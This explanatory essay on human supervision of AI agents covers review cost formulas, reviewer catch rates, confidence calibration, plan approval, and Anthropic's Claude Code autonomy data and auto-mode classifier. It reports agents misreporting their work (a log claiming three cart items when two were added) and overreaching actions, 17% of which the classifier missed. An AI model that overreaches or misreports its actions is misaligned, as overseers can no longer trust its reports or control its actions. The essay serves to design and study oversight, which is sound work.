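The calculation treats the errors as independent, which they may not be. If five employees share the queue and differ in how carefully they check, the true uncertainty is greater, and 20 errors each are too few to judge any one of them reliably. The overall catch rate can also hide a weakness. A reviewer who catches 48 of 50 wrong amounts but only 12 of 50 faked photos has an overall rate of 60%, but her approval provides very little protection against fraud.

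Wrong rejections matter because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything. Suppose the employee stops six of the day's ten bad refunds but also rejects 2% of the 490 good ones. She prevents six mistakes but makes about ten, so the shop ends the day with about 14 mistakes instead of the ten the agent would have made alone. Whether her review is still worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

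If the employee catches few errors, the shop can look for the cause by changing one condition at a time and testing again with new errors of the same kinds. If she catches many more when she can't see the agent's recommendation, she has been deferring to it. If she does better with four minutes per case, or with the original order on her screen, she lacked time or information. If she does well when errors are common and badly when they are rare, the problem is more likely her attention. Testing her unassisted work every six months would show whether her skill is fading.

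The shop should also tell her the results, since the planted cases may be the only ones where she reliably learns that she was wrong. Tying her pay to the score would be unwise, because she might get very good at recognising planted errors without getting better at catching real ones.

Rare tasks are harder to test. With only three database changes a week, the shop can't slip in 100 bad ones without the engineer noticing. It could ask her to review 20 flawed changes on a copy of the database, but if she caught 12, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate would run from 39% to 78%, which is too wide to show whether she catches most errors.

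## Calculating whether human review is worth its cost

Once the shop has measured how often its agent is wrong and how many of those errors a reviewer catches, it can calculate whether approval is worth paying for. The calculation needs six numbers:

- *p* is the error rate, the share of cases the agent gets wrong.
- *L* is the average loss from an error that nobody catches.
- *r* is the cost of reviewing one case.
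- *c* is the catch rate, the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer stops.
- *f* is the wrong-rejection rate, the share of the agent's correct decisions that the reviewer rejects.
- *m* is the average cost of a wrong rejection, such as a delay or an annoyed customer.

Under full automation, every error goes through:

*cost per case with full automation = pL*

With approval, the shop pays *r* for every case, right or wrong. The reviewer misses a share 1 − *c* of the errors, which costs *p*(1 − *c*)*L*. The agent is right in a share 1 − *p* of cases, and she rejects a share *f* of those, which costs (1 − *p*)*fm*. Together:

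*cost per case with review = r + p(1 − c)L + (1 − p)fm*

Review is cheaper when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

*review pays when pcL > r + (1 − p)fm*

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents. The right side is the cost of her time and her own mistakes.

### A refund and a bulk order

Suppose the shop's agent handles refunds and places bulk orders with factories for next season's stock. A bad refund pays out $60, but the shop recovers about half, so *L* is $30. Four minutes of an employee's time costs $2. A bad bulk order leaves the shop with $50,000 of lamps it can't sell. All the numbers are invented.

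| | Refund | Bulk order |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*p*) | 2% | 2% |
| Loss per uncaught error (*L*) | $30 | $50,000 |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 70% | 70% |
| Review cost (*r*) | $2 | $40 |
| Wrong-rejection rate (*f*) | 1% | 5% |
| Cost of a wrong rejection (*m*) | $5 | $500 |
| **Review saves, per case** | $0.42 | $700 |
| **Review costs, per case** | $2.05 | $64.50 |
| Total cost with full automation | $0.60 | $1,000 |
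| Total cost with review | $2.23 | $364.50 |

Reviewing every refund costs about five times what it saves. Even a reviewer who caught every error would save only 60 cents per refund, which is less than the review costs. Review would save more than it costs if the average loss were above about $146, so that is a sensible threshold for the shop to use between small and large refunds.

For bulk orders, review saves more than ten times what it costs, even though the agent is wrong as often on orders as on refunds. Review is worth its cost for orders but not for refunds, and neither conclusion depends on precise measurements. If the agent's error rate on orders were only 0.5% and the reviewer caught only 40% of errors, review would still save $100 per order and cost about $65. If the error rate on refunds were 4% and the reviewer caught 90% of errors, review would save $1.08 per refund and still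 cost about $2.05.

As the agent improves, its errors become rarer and harder to catch, so the shop has to measure the catch rate again after a major improvement. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are very costly, cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that keeping supervisors vigilant takes more pay as the AI gets more accurate. Suppose the agent's error rate on bulk orders falls to 0.2%. If reviewers still catch 70% of errors, review saves $70 and costs $65. If the catch rate falls to 50%, review saves only $50 and is no longer worth its cost.

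### When the reviewer catches almost nothing

Suppose the agent is still wrong in 2% of bulk orders, but the reviewer catches only 5% of the errors. Her review saves an average of $50 per order and still costs $64.50, so the shop would be $14.50 per order better off without her. This doesn't justify full automation, which would still lose an average of $1,000 per order.

A third option is to have a person do the task. If a buyer spends $200 worth of time placing an order and gets 1% of orders wrong, the expected cost is $200 plus 1% of $50,000, or $700. That is less than full automation ($1,000) or the poor review ($1,014.50), but more than the good review ($364.50). Review becomes cheaper than the buyer once the reviewer catches more than about 36% of errors. So the shop should either improve its review or give the orders back to the buyer.

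*The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated companies, argues that an AI tool is likely to beat doing the work by hand, even if someone reviews everything, when checking the output takes much less work than producing it. Copying fields out of a document is one example. The tool is unlikely to be worth using for work that needs a lot of judgement, because checking takes nearly as long as deciding.

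*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the choice between all three options and includes the cost of fixing what the reviewer finds, which the formula above leaves out. In the model, a worker who spots an error redoes the task herself and may get it wrong. For the bulk orders with good review, this adds $2.80 per order for the buyer's time and $7 for her own mistakes, which doesn't change the answer.

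Huang and colleagues are mainly concerned that the reviewer chooses how carefully to check, and her costs differ from the company's. Suppose a bad order would hurt her standing by as much as losing $1,000. A proper check then saves her an average of $14 (2% × 70% × $1,000) for $40 worth of effort, so even without automation bias she has good reason to click "approve" without looking. They also show that she may abruptly stop checking, because a small change in how well she can check is enough to make it no longer worth her while. A company could lose its review this way without anyone deciding to drop it.

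### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

The agent's errors probably aren't spread evenly over the 500 daily refunds. Suppose it is wrong on 0.5% of the 450 straightforward ones and 15.5% of the 50 doubtful ones, which still averages 2%. Full automation costs the shop $300 a day, and reviewing everything costs about $1,115. Reviewing only the 50 doubtful refunds costs about $239, less than either.

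Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, the system should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that can hand a case to a person. The model should hand it over when its confidence is below 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost). For a refund with a labour cost of 2 and an error cost of 30, the threshold is 1 − 2/30, or about 93%.

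That version assumes the person is always right. Allowing for a reviewer who misses some errors and wrongly rejects some good decisions gives a different cut-off:

*review a case when its chance of error > (r + fm) / (cL + fm)*

For refunds, the cut-off is a 9.7% chance of error, so the agent can act alone when it is at least 90.3% sure. For bulk orders, the cut-off is about 0.19%. The shop would need around 1,600 orders in a row without an error to show that a group of orders is that safe, so in practice it should review every bulk order.

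An agent may also be unsure what someone wants. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz considered this problem for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and could open the calendar to schedule a meeting. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this. It then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead, depending on which option had the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probability.

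Suppose opening an unwanted calendar causes the user 10 points of annoyance, failing to open a wanted one causes 5, and asking a question always causes 1. If the probability that the user wants the calendar is *g*, doing nothing causes 5*g* points on average and opening it causes 10(1 − *g*). The program should therefore do nothing when *g* is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 90%, and open the calendar when it is above 90%. These thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the probability needed for acting.

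*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated selective review for food benefits in the United States, where states could soon have to pay large sums if too many payments are wrong. One method used a statistical risk score to choose which applications staff should check. Another also used AI to flag specific problems, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In the typical state where both methods met the target for payment errors, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags.

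The simulation assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects 80% of the real errors flagged, while searching one part of an application takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. It therefore assumed that flags lower *r* and raise *c*. Chohlas-Wood didn't test a real AI system, so the result shows what flags would be worth if they worked that well. Flags also can't reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned. Flags alone met the target in only 19 of the 27 jurisdictions that started above it, compared with 26 for the combination.

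### Why the agent's confidence has to be right

Selective review requires knowing which cases are doubtful, and the obvious way to identify them is by the agent's own confidence. This works only if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that the agent is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. If the agent reports 97% confidence on the 50 doubtful refunds but is right in only 84.5% of them, none of them reaches a reviewer, and the shop has fully automated its refunds without choosing to.

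Agents have been badly overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI models estimate whether finished code changes were correct, including changes by the same model. Reviewers built on GPT-5.2 Codex predicted a 73% success rate when the true rate was 35%. Those built on Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% when it was 22%, and those built on Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% when it was 27%. Newer models have replaced all three, but a company would need to test its own agent before assuming the problem has gone.

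A company can correct an agent's confidence scores by comparing past scores with past results. If refunds at 95% confidence were right 85% of the time, the shop can read 95% as 85%. Kaddour and colleagues found that this kind of correction almost eliminated the calibration error for GPT-5.2 Codex. But the model had given its successes and failures very similar scores, and a correction can't separate them. Nearly every change would get a corrected score of around 35%, which is accurate on average but doesn't help the company decide which changes to review.

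An average can hide errors in opposite directions, too. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as approving loans and predicting hotel cancellations. On average, GPT-5-mini appeared to estimate its own accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some content moderation cases. The shop would therefore need to check calibration separately for each kind of refund.

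The same experiments suggest the shop shouldn't leave the cut-off to the agent. When the researchers told the models how accurate their predictions were, GPT-5-mini tended to act unless accuracy fell to about 53%, while GPT-5-nano handed over most cases below about 91%. A third model, trained to compare the expected costs step by step, made almost perfect choices when it knew its accuracy. Without that information, its score fell from 100% to about 84%. Ordinary software can do the arithmetic, so the difficult part is getting a reliable probability.

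Training can make an agent's confidence a better guide to whether it will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the outcome of a task in a simulated household. Its average calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

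Even perfectly calibrated error estimates wouldn't be enough to decide which cases to review, because a person can't help with all of them. Two cases might each have a 30% chance of error, one because the customer's photo is too blurry for the agent and the other because the order number is missing. An employee can look up the order number, so her catch rate for that kind of case is close to 100%. But the photo may be too blurry for her as well, and then her catch rate is close to zero.

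Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured whether help was worth its cost by replaying an agent's tasks from the same point with and without it. Among cases with a high predicted risk of failure, handing over was the best choice in 46% and giving up in 48%. They then trained a controller to predict when help would be worth its cost. On 300 new tasks with a stronger AI model as the helper, it asked for help on fewer tasks than a controller based on the risk of failure (35% compared with 48%), and more tasks succeeded (45% compared with 37%).

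The agent will still make some errors with high confidence. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) identifies such errors as the main way this kind of handover fails. The shop can find them only by checking a random sample of the agent's high-confidence refunds.

### When a person makes good advice worse

The formulas so far assume the reviewer simply accepts or rejects the agent's decision, but people often combine the AI's advice with what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, February 2026) presents a mathematical model of this. "Bayesian" means the model treats beliefs as probabilities and updates them with evidence.

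Suppose the shop's buyer wants to estimate how many lamps will sell next season. She knows last year's sales and has heard that a competitor is closing. The AI has last year's sales too, plus search trends she hasn't seen. If she combines the two estimates ideally, she counts last year's sales only once and accounts for both the competitor's closing and the search trends. Her estimate is then better than the AI's alone, because it includes the news about the competitor. In the model, full automation is never the best choice for a person who uses advice this well.

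But people tend to treat agreement between two sources as confirmation even when both rely on the same evidence. If the buyer weights the two estimates by their usual accuracy and averages them, she counts last year's sales twice. If those sales were unusually high, she orders too many lamps.

Amin and colleagues describe each source by its precision, which is higher when its errors are smaller. Let *b* be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, *h* the person's and *a* the AI's, and let *s* be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The expected squared errors are:

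*AI alone = 1 / (b + a)*

*person who double-counts = 1 / (b + h + a) + 2sa / (b + h + a)²*

The last term is the penalty for shared evidence, and it disappears when *s* is zero. With *b* and *h* both set to 1 and half of the AI's evidence shared, the model gives these errors:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ideal use | Person with AI, double-counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as precise as the person | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
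| AI 1.8 times as precise | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.355 | 0.388 |

When a person and an AI are equally good, working together helps even if the person double-counts the evidence they share. Once the AI is about 1.4 times as precise as the person, it does better alone. This threshold falls as they share more evidence. If they share more than half, a weak AI makes the person do worse than working alone.

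This result depends on several assumptions. The unknown quantity and the errors follow normal distributions (bell curves), and the loss from a mistake grows with the square of its size. The person knows how accurate she and the AI usually are, and she goes wrong only in treating the AI's evidence as independent of her own. The share of evidence they have in common stays fixed as the AI improves. She makes one decision and never learns from it, so the model's prediction that automation eventually does better applies to people who don't get better at using AI.

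The model also leaves out the cost of the person's time. In the second row of the table, ideal use reduces the error by less than 1% compared with the AI alone. The claim that the person always adds value is true there, but few companies would pay a buyer's salary for so small an improvement.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found evidence of double-counting among 227 professional radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their average performance. The best explanation of their answers was that they treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own and also gave it too little weight. The theoretical model leaves out this underweighting.

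Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the alternative of dividing cases between AI and people. In their fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give the rest to people. Showing those people the AI's estimate added almost nothing. When the researchers recalculated with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026, the best division was barely more accurate than full automation.

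### Where expected cost misleads

All these calculations compare expected costs, which are averages over many cases. An average is a good guide when losses are frequent, small and independent, as most bad refunds are.

Errors that affect many cases at once can have the same average cost as scattered errors but need a different response. Suppose the refund agent works perfectly on 49 days out of 50, and on the other day a fault makes all 500 refunds wrong. The error rate is still 2% and the average cost is still $300 a day, but the whole $15,000 loss comes on one day. An employee could check the first 20 refunds each morning before the agent pays any others, for about $40. On the bad day she would almost certainly notice the problem within the first few refunds and stop the agent, provided that the fault is one she can recognise. A company using the formula would reject reviewing every refund,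 and would miss this much cheaper check because the formula treats each case separately.

Averages also hide losses that a company couldn't survive. Suppose the shop has $400,000, and one bulk order in 10,000 would lose it $1 million. The expected loss is $100 per order, so a safeguard costing $120 per order costs $20 more than it saves on average. But without the safeguard, a shop that places 250 orders a year has about a 2.5% chance of going bankrupt each year, and about 22% over ten years. Once bankrupt, it can't make up the loss on later orders. For such risks, the shop should first decide what chance of bankruptcy it can accept, then compare costs only among the options that meet that limit.

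*L* and *m* also depend on whose losses the calculation includes. Chohlas-Wood counts the cost of the state's reviewers, but not the harm to applicants who wait longer for food benefits because of a false flag or whom the state wrongly refuses. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges this and recommends also measuring delays and access to the correct benefits. The person doing the calculation can include other people's losses, but may have little incentive to, because their organization pays the reviewer's salary while many of the losses she prevents would have fallen on others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as automation gets cheaper faster than checking does, economic pressure will push companies to use agents without verification and let hidden risks build up.

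Some objections to automation would remain even if it caused no losses. A person who is refused a loan may want someone to hear her side, even if the agent is more accurate than any loan officer. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky allow for a social preference that people make the final decision, and they calculate the best policy both with and without automation. This seems better than inventing a dollar value for being heard. It also shows how much accuracy or money would be lost by following the preference, so people can openly debate whether to accept that loss.

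## Choosing how people supervise the agent and what it shows them

The cost formulas mostly compared full automation with an employee who approves cases one at a time. A company can supervise an agent in other ways, and each lets different mistakes through.

| Form of supervision | Work for people | Delay | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | High, and it grows with volume | Every action waits for a person | Errors in what the agent looked up, and whatever a tired reviewer waves through |
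| Approving a plan | One review per job | One wait at the start | Mistakes in carrying out a good plan |
| Veto | Someone has to keep watching | None, unless the software holds actions for a while | Anything nobody notices in time |
| Automated checks with escalation | Low, and much of it false alarms | Usually seconds | Errors the check doesn't recognise |
| Sampled audits | As much as the company chooses | None | Most individual errors, and rare kinds of error |
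| Hard limits on access | Setting the limits and updating them | None inside the limits | Every error inside the limits |

Hard limits are the only option here that works even if nobody recognises the mistake. Audits find errors only after the damage is done. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing finished output isn't a reliable way to catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents while they work.

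A veto on an irreversible action has to come before the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes anything later as notification rather than control. The shop could hold each refund for an hour before the money leaves. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends making actions reversible in this way wherever possible, with drafts, trial runs and recycle bins. It also recommends deciding explicitly how to supervise each kind of action. Browsing may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or approval.

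Most jobs will need a mixture of supervision methods. The shop might set hard limits on its reminder agent and audit it occasionally, and delay small refunds so that someone can veto them. For a database change, it might require approval of the plan and further approval before any step it can't reverse. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who already combine methods when they use coding agents, setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

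### Approving a plan

Plan approval looks like a good compromise because a person makes one decision per job instead of dozens. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested it with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. The agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights, and carried it out in a simulation. One group could edit the plan, another could correct each action during execution, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

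Three of the six plans started with a perfect score of 5, and editing lowered their average scores to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing helped with a currency exchange, where the original plan put two transactions in one step and the agent always missed one of them. Even so, only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit that plan got the right result.

People also judged the plans poorly. On the three tasks that began with a flawed plan, their trust matched the plan's quality in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and group. Most people trusted the flawed plan, and being able to edit it didn't help overall.

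Even with a top-scoring plan, the agent got 235 of 717 tasks wrong, mostly because it filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a usable action. Nobody could have caught those mistakes by reading the plan. Correcting the agent during execution helped most with a trip to Japan, where it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. With the original plan, correct results on that task rose from 6% to 23%. But across all six tasks, involving people in planning or execution didn't reliably improve the results, and both made the work more demanding.

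Newer models would probably write better plans and make fewer mistakes in following them. Reviewers would then find fewer flaws to fix, and their edits would be more likely to make a good plan worse, so the case for letting people edit every plan may weaken as agents improve.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four forms of supervision, with 48 people overseeing agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based forms, but people's success at correcting such actions once they were visible didn't improve to the same degree. A company that relies on plan approval therefore still needs a way to catch what goes wrong after approval.

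A plan also gives people a chance to tell the agent things it doesn't know. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft prototype in which people can edit the plan, take over the browser, and approve actions that may be irreversible. On 162 benchmark tasks, the agent completed 30.3% alone and 51.9% with help from another language model that had access to a human-written plan for each task. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks, and the helper supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks. Well-informed help can be valuable, but a busy employee may be less attentive than the simulated helper.

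#### Checks along the way

A person can also check the work at a few points between the plan and the finished job. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled where to put those checks. They observed that people who find a mistake at the end usually go back to the beginning to look for the first wrong step, correct it, and wait while the agent redoes everything after it. An earlier check also takes time, but it limits how far back they have to go.

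The model works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time. In a five-step example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and an 85% to 90% chance on each of the others. Once the user has verified the first step, the model schedules checks after the second, third and fifth. It skips the fourth because the agent is reliable enough by then that a check isn't worth the time.

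In an experiment with 48 people, checking a simulated agent's work at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The agent's speed and accuracy were fixed. The model used to time the checks assumes that anyone who checks a wrong step will notice the error, and it accounts only for time. It could therefore let an agent send a damaging email because stopping to ask would take too long. An irreversible step needs a check beforehand, whatever the model recommends.

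### How people supervise a coding agent in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is based on millions of interactions with the company's models. Part of it covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks users to approve its actions by default but lets them switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions' experience used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%.

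More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions' experience. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something needs their attention.

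This is plausible. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) argues more generally that delegating a lot and recovering quickly from problems may be better oversight than delegating little and inspecting nothing. But the same figures could mean that people supervise less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised them as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even an interruption rate of 9% leaves more than nine turns in ten uninterrupted.

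Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder jobs that need more input. Only people who like the product are likely to reach 750 sessions, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from other users leaving rather than from anyone changing their habits.

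*Looks Fine to Me* reports an experiment on how often people fix hidden faults in an agent's code, which can't be measured from usage logs. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with a coding agent, which sometimes produced code that passed the visible tests but had a hidden fault. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults. Better programmers fixed more, but people with more experience using agents did no better than others. In 79% of the cases they missed, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

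The people who fixed faults also spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43% when they missed the fault), possibly because they were reading or thinking. Interruptions are therefore a poor measure of attention. Someone who hasn't typed for ten minutes may be studying the code or, like one interviewee, scrolling through YouTube.

In the Claude Code data, experienced users approve fewer actions individually. The data don't show whether these users catch fewer mistakes, because Anthropic didn't compare their interventions with a known set of errors. Less intervention could also be a reasonable response to a better agent. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

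The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Claude stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. These questions help people supervise the agent if they come at the right moments, but the study didn't establish whether they do.

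#### Agents beyond Claude Code

The other part of the study covers nearly a million tool calls, or individual uses of a tool, by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 80% came from agents with some apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. Apparent involvement was lower for complex work (67%) than for the simplest (87%), perhaps because complex work has too many steps for a person to approve each one.

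The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 apparently irreversible actions in the sample. The sample counts tool calls rather than jobs, so an agent that makes 200 small edits to a program counts for much more than one that makes a single large payment. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Code is unusually easy to test before release, so ways of supervising agents that work for programmers may not suit other kinds of work.

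Anthropic studied its own product and benefits commercially if customers are comfortable giving agents more autonomy. It also argues that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, a policy that would suit its business. Anthropic is open about the study's limits and offers several of the alternative explanations itself, but independent researchers would need similar data to test the conclusions.

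### Letting software do the approving

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests for approval. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This may well happen, but the 93% acceptance rate doesn't prove it.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 70 are bad. A careful user who refuses exactly those 70 and a careless user who refuses 70 at random both have an approval rate of 93%, but the careless user stops only about five of the bad requests. If only ten requests had been bad, a user with the same approval rate would have refused at least 60 harmless ones and might be too cautious.

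Auto mode replaces most of these requests with an automated check. It allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later. For each riskier action, a language model decides whether the user has authorised it. A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders anything the first flags.

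When the check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and hand over to a person. This escalation rule keeps an occasional false alarm from interrupting anyone.

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test left out overreaching that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for the software to detect.

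The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more overreaching actions through. A company using such a check has to decide which error is worse, and the answer may differ between a test server and a payroll system.

False alarms also matter because bad actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 overreaches. In 100,000 actions, the check would stop 83 of the 100 bad ones and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five blocks in six would be false alarms. If every block went to an employee, she would soon have good reason to expect the next one to be a false alarm.

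Anthropic considers the check much better than having no approvals, but possibly worse than carefully reviewing every action. It says the check shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. For ordinary work, an 83% catch rate might be higher than many human reviewers achieve, but a company would have to test both on the same actions to find out.

### What the reviewer needs to see

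Besides the next action and the reason for it, a person deciding whether to stop a refund needs to know what might be wrong with it and whether she can reverse it. A fuller version of the shop's earlier example screen could show:

- **Next action:** refund $60 to the card used for order 4471.
- **Reason:** the photo shows a crack, and the order is nine days old. Both link to the originals.
- **Uncertainty:** the agent couldn't find out whether the customer had already received a replacement. Staff reversed 4 of the last 100 similar refunds.
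- **Undo:** payment leaves at 3.15 pm. Stop it here.

People need to see the exact action because "resolve the complaint" could refer to many different actions. The reversal rate is based on past results rather than the agent's own confidence. Links to the originals let people check the agent's account of its work, which can be wrong. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that users complain of agents misrepresenting what they did, and suggests showing evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short replays.

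*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes a participant who asked an agent to order a pizza and some extras. The participant believed the log, which recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. In another task, 12 people used the agent to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. For six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six noticed.

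These people already had a detailed record of every step, but several found it long and repetitive, and they could easily miss a small but important guess by the agent. People can also miss errors when they see a shorter summary, depending on what it shows. In a second study of 12 people, the researchers tried several kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of what the agent had done, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

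The tasks differed between the designs, so this comparison is only suggestive. The list also took longer, about nine minutes for each wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart. Several people said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A process that looks reasonable can make people confident in a result without helping them check it. In the Patras shop, too, previews and reasons increased trust without clearly changing how often people overrode the assistant.

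The shop should start each screen with the few facts that could change the decision and keep the full record one click away. It should also test any new screen with planted errors, because employees may prefer a screen that makes them feel better informed even if they catch no more mistakes with it.

### Whether high automation can leave people in control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, disputes the five-level scale's implication that people lose control as automation increases. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a good design can have a lot of both. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes the wider approach that he helped to found, which holds that AI should strengthen people's abilities rather than replace them.

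A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the user chooses the subject, sees a preview, decides when to take the picture and can delete it. Removing the automatic focus would give her more to do without helping her much to get the picture she wants.

The refund agent could work similarly. It could gather the evidence, decide whether to refund and prepare the payment, while an employee sets the spending limits, sees what is about to happen and can stop it. This is better for her than an approval queue where she can only click "yes" or "no" on a poor summary. Shneiderman's argument is a useful objection to the assumption that more approval steps always give people more control.

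But the camera's user has advantages the employee lacks. She takes one picture at a time, she can judge it at a glance, and a bad one does no harm. The employee faces 500 refunds a day, and some errors aren't visible on the screen. The employee can control the rules for all 500, but can't give each one enough attention to control it individually. Even the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, who could read, test and rewrite everything the agent produced, missed most of the hidden faults.

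So high automation and high control can coexist if control means setting goals and limits, or being able to intervene. The shop can't tell from the design alone whether employees will notice when they need to intervene, but it could test this by planting the same kinds of error before and after giving the agent more autonomy. If employees stop as many errors as before, with less work, the shop has gained automation without losing control. The shop shouldn't assume this will happen, because the older experiments on automation give some reason to expect that employees will stop fewer errors.

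### Widening autonomy and withdrawing it

The shop can change how it supervises the agent over time. It could start by having a person approve every refund, then switch to a one-hour hold, during which a person can veto the refund, for refunds under $50 on parcels that the courier's record confirms are missing. If that goes well, it could fully automate those refunds under a daily cap before considering larger ones. Feng and colleagues have proposed certificates that would cap an agent's level of autonomy, as Changkun notes on a software blog. The shop could write an internal version that states the task, the limits, the exact version of the agent, and the evidence behind the decision.

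Each increase in autonomy should depend on results from the cases it will cover, so good results on refunds under $50 aren't enough to justify letting the agent issue refunds of $500. It also helps to change only one thing at a time, because if the shop raises the limit and replaces the model in the same week, it won't know which change caused any new errors.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a way to keep an estimate of the agent's accuracy up to date. It starts from earlier test results and adds each new success or failure:

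*estimated accuracy = (earlier successes + new successes) / (all earlier and new cases)*

Estimating an agent's accuracy from all its past cases works well for building up evidence slowly, but it is a poor way to detect a sudden decline. Suppose the agent has been right in 9,800 of 10,000 cases and then gets 50 of the next 500 wrong. Its error rate has jumped from 2% to 10%, but its estimated accuracy falls only from 98% to 97.6%. The decision to withdraw autonomy should therefore be based on recent cases.

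A simple rule is to audit 100 random refunds a week and tighten supervision if six or more are wrong. If the true error rate stays at 2%, this will raise a false alarm about once every 15 months. If the rate jumps to 8%, the rule has an 82% chance of catching it in the first week. If it rises only to 5%, the chance is 38%, so a smaller deterioration could take several weeks to detect. At four minutes each, the audits take less than seven hours a week.

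Some events should lead to tighter supervision without waiting for the weekly count:

- The agent does something it had no permission to do, even if the result is correct.
- The supplier changes the model, or the shop gives the agent a new tool.
- The logs stop recording, so nobody can tell what the agent did.
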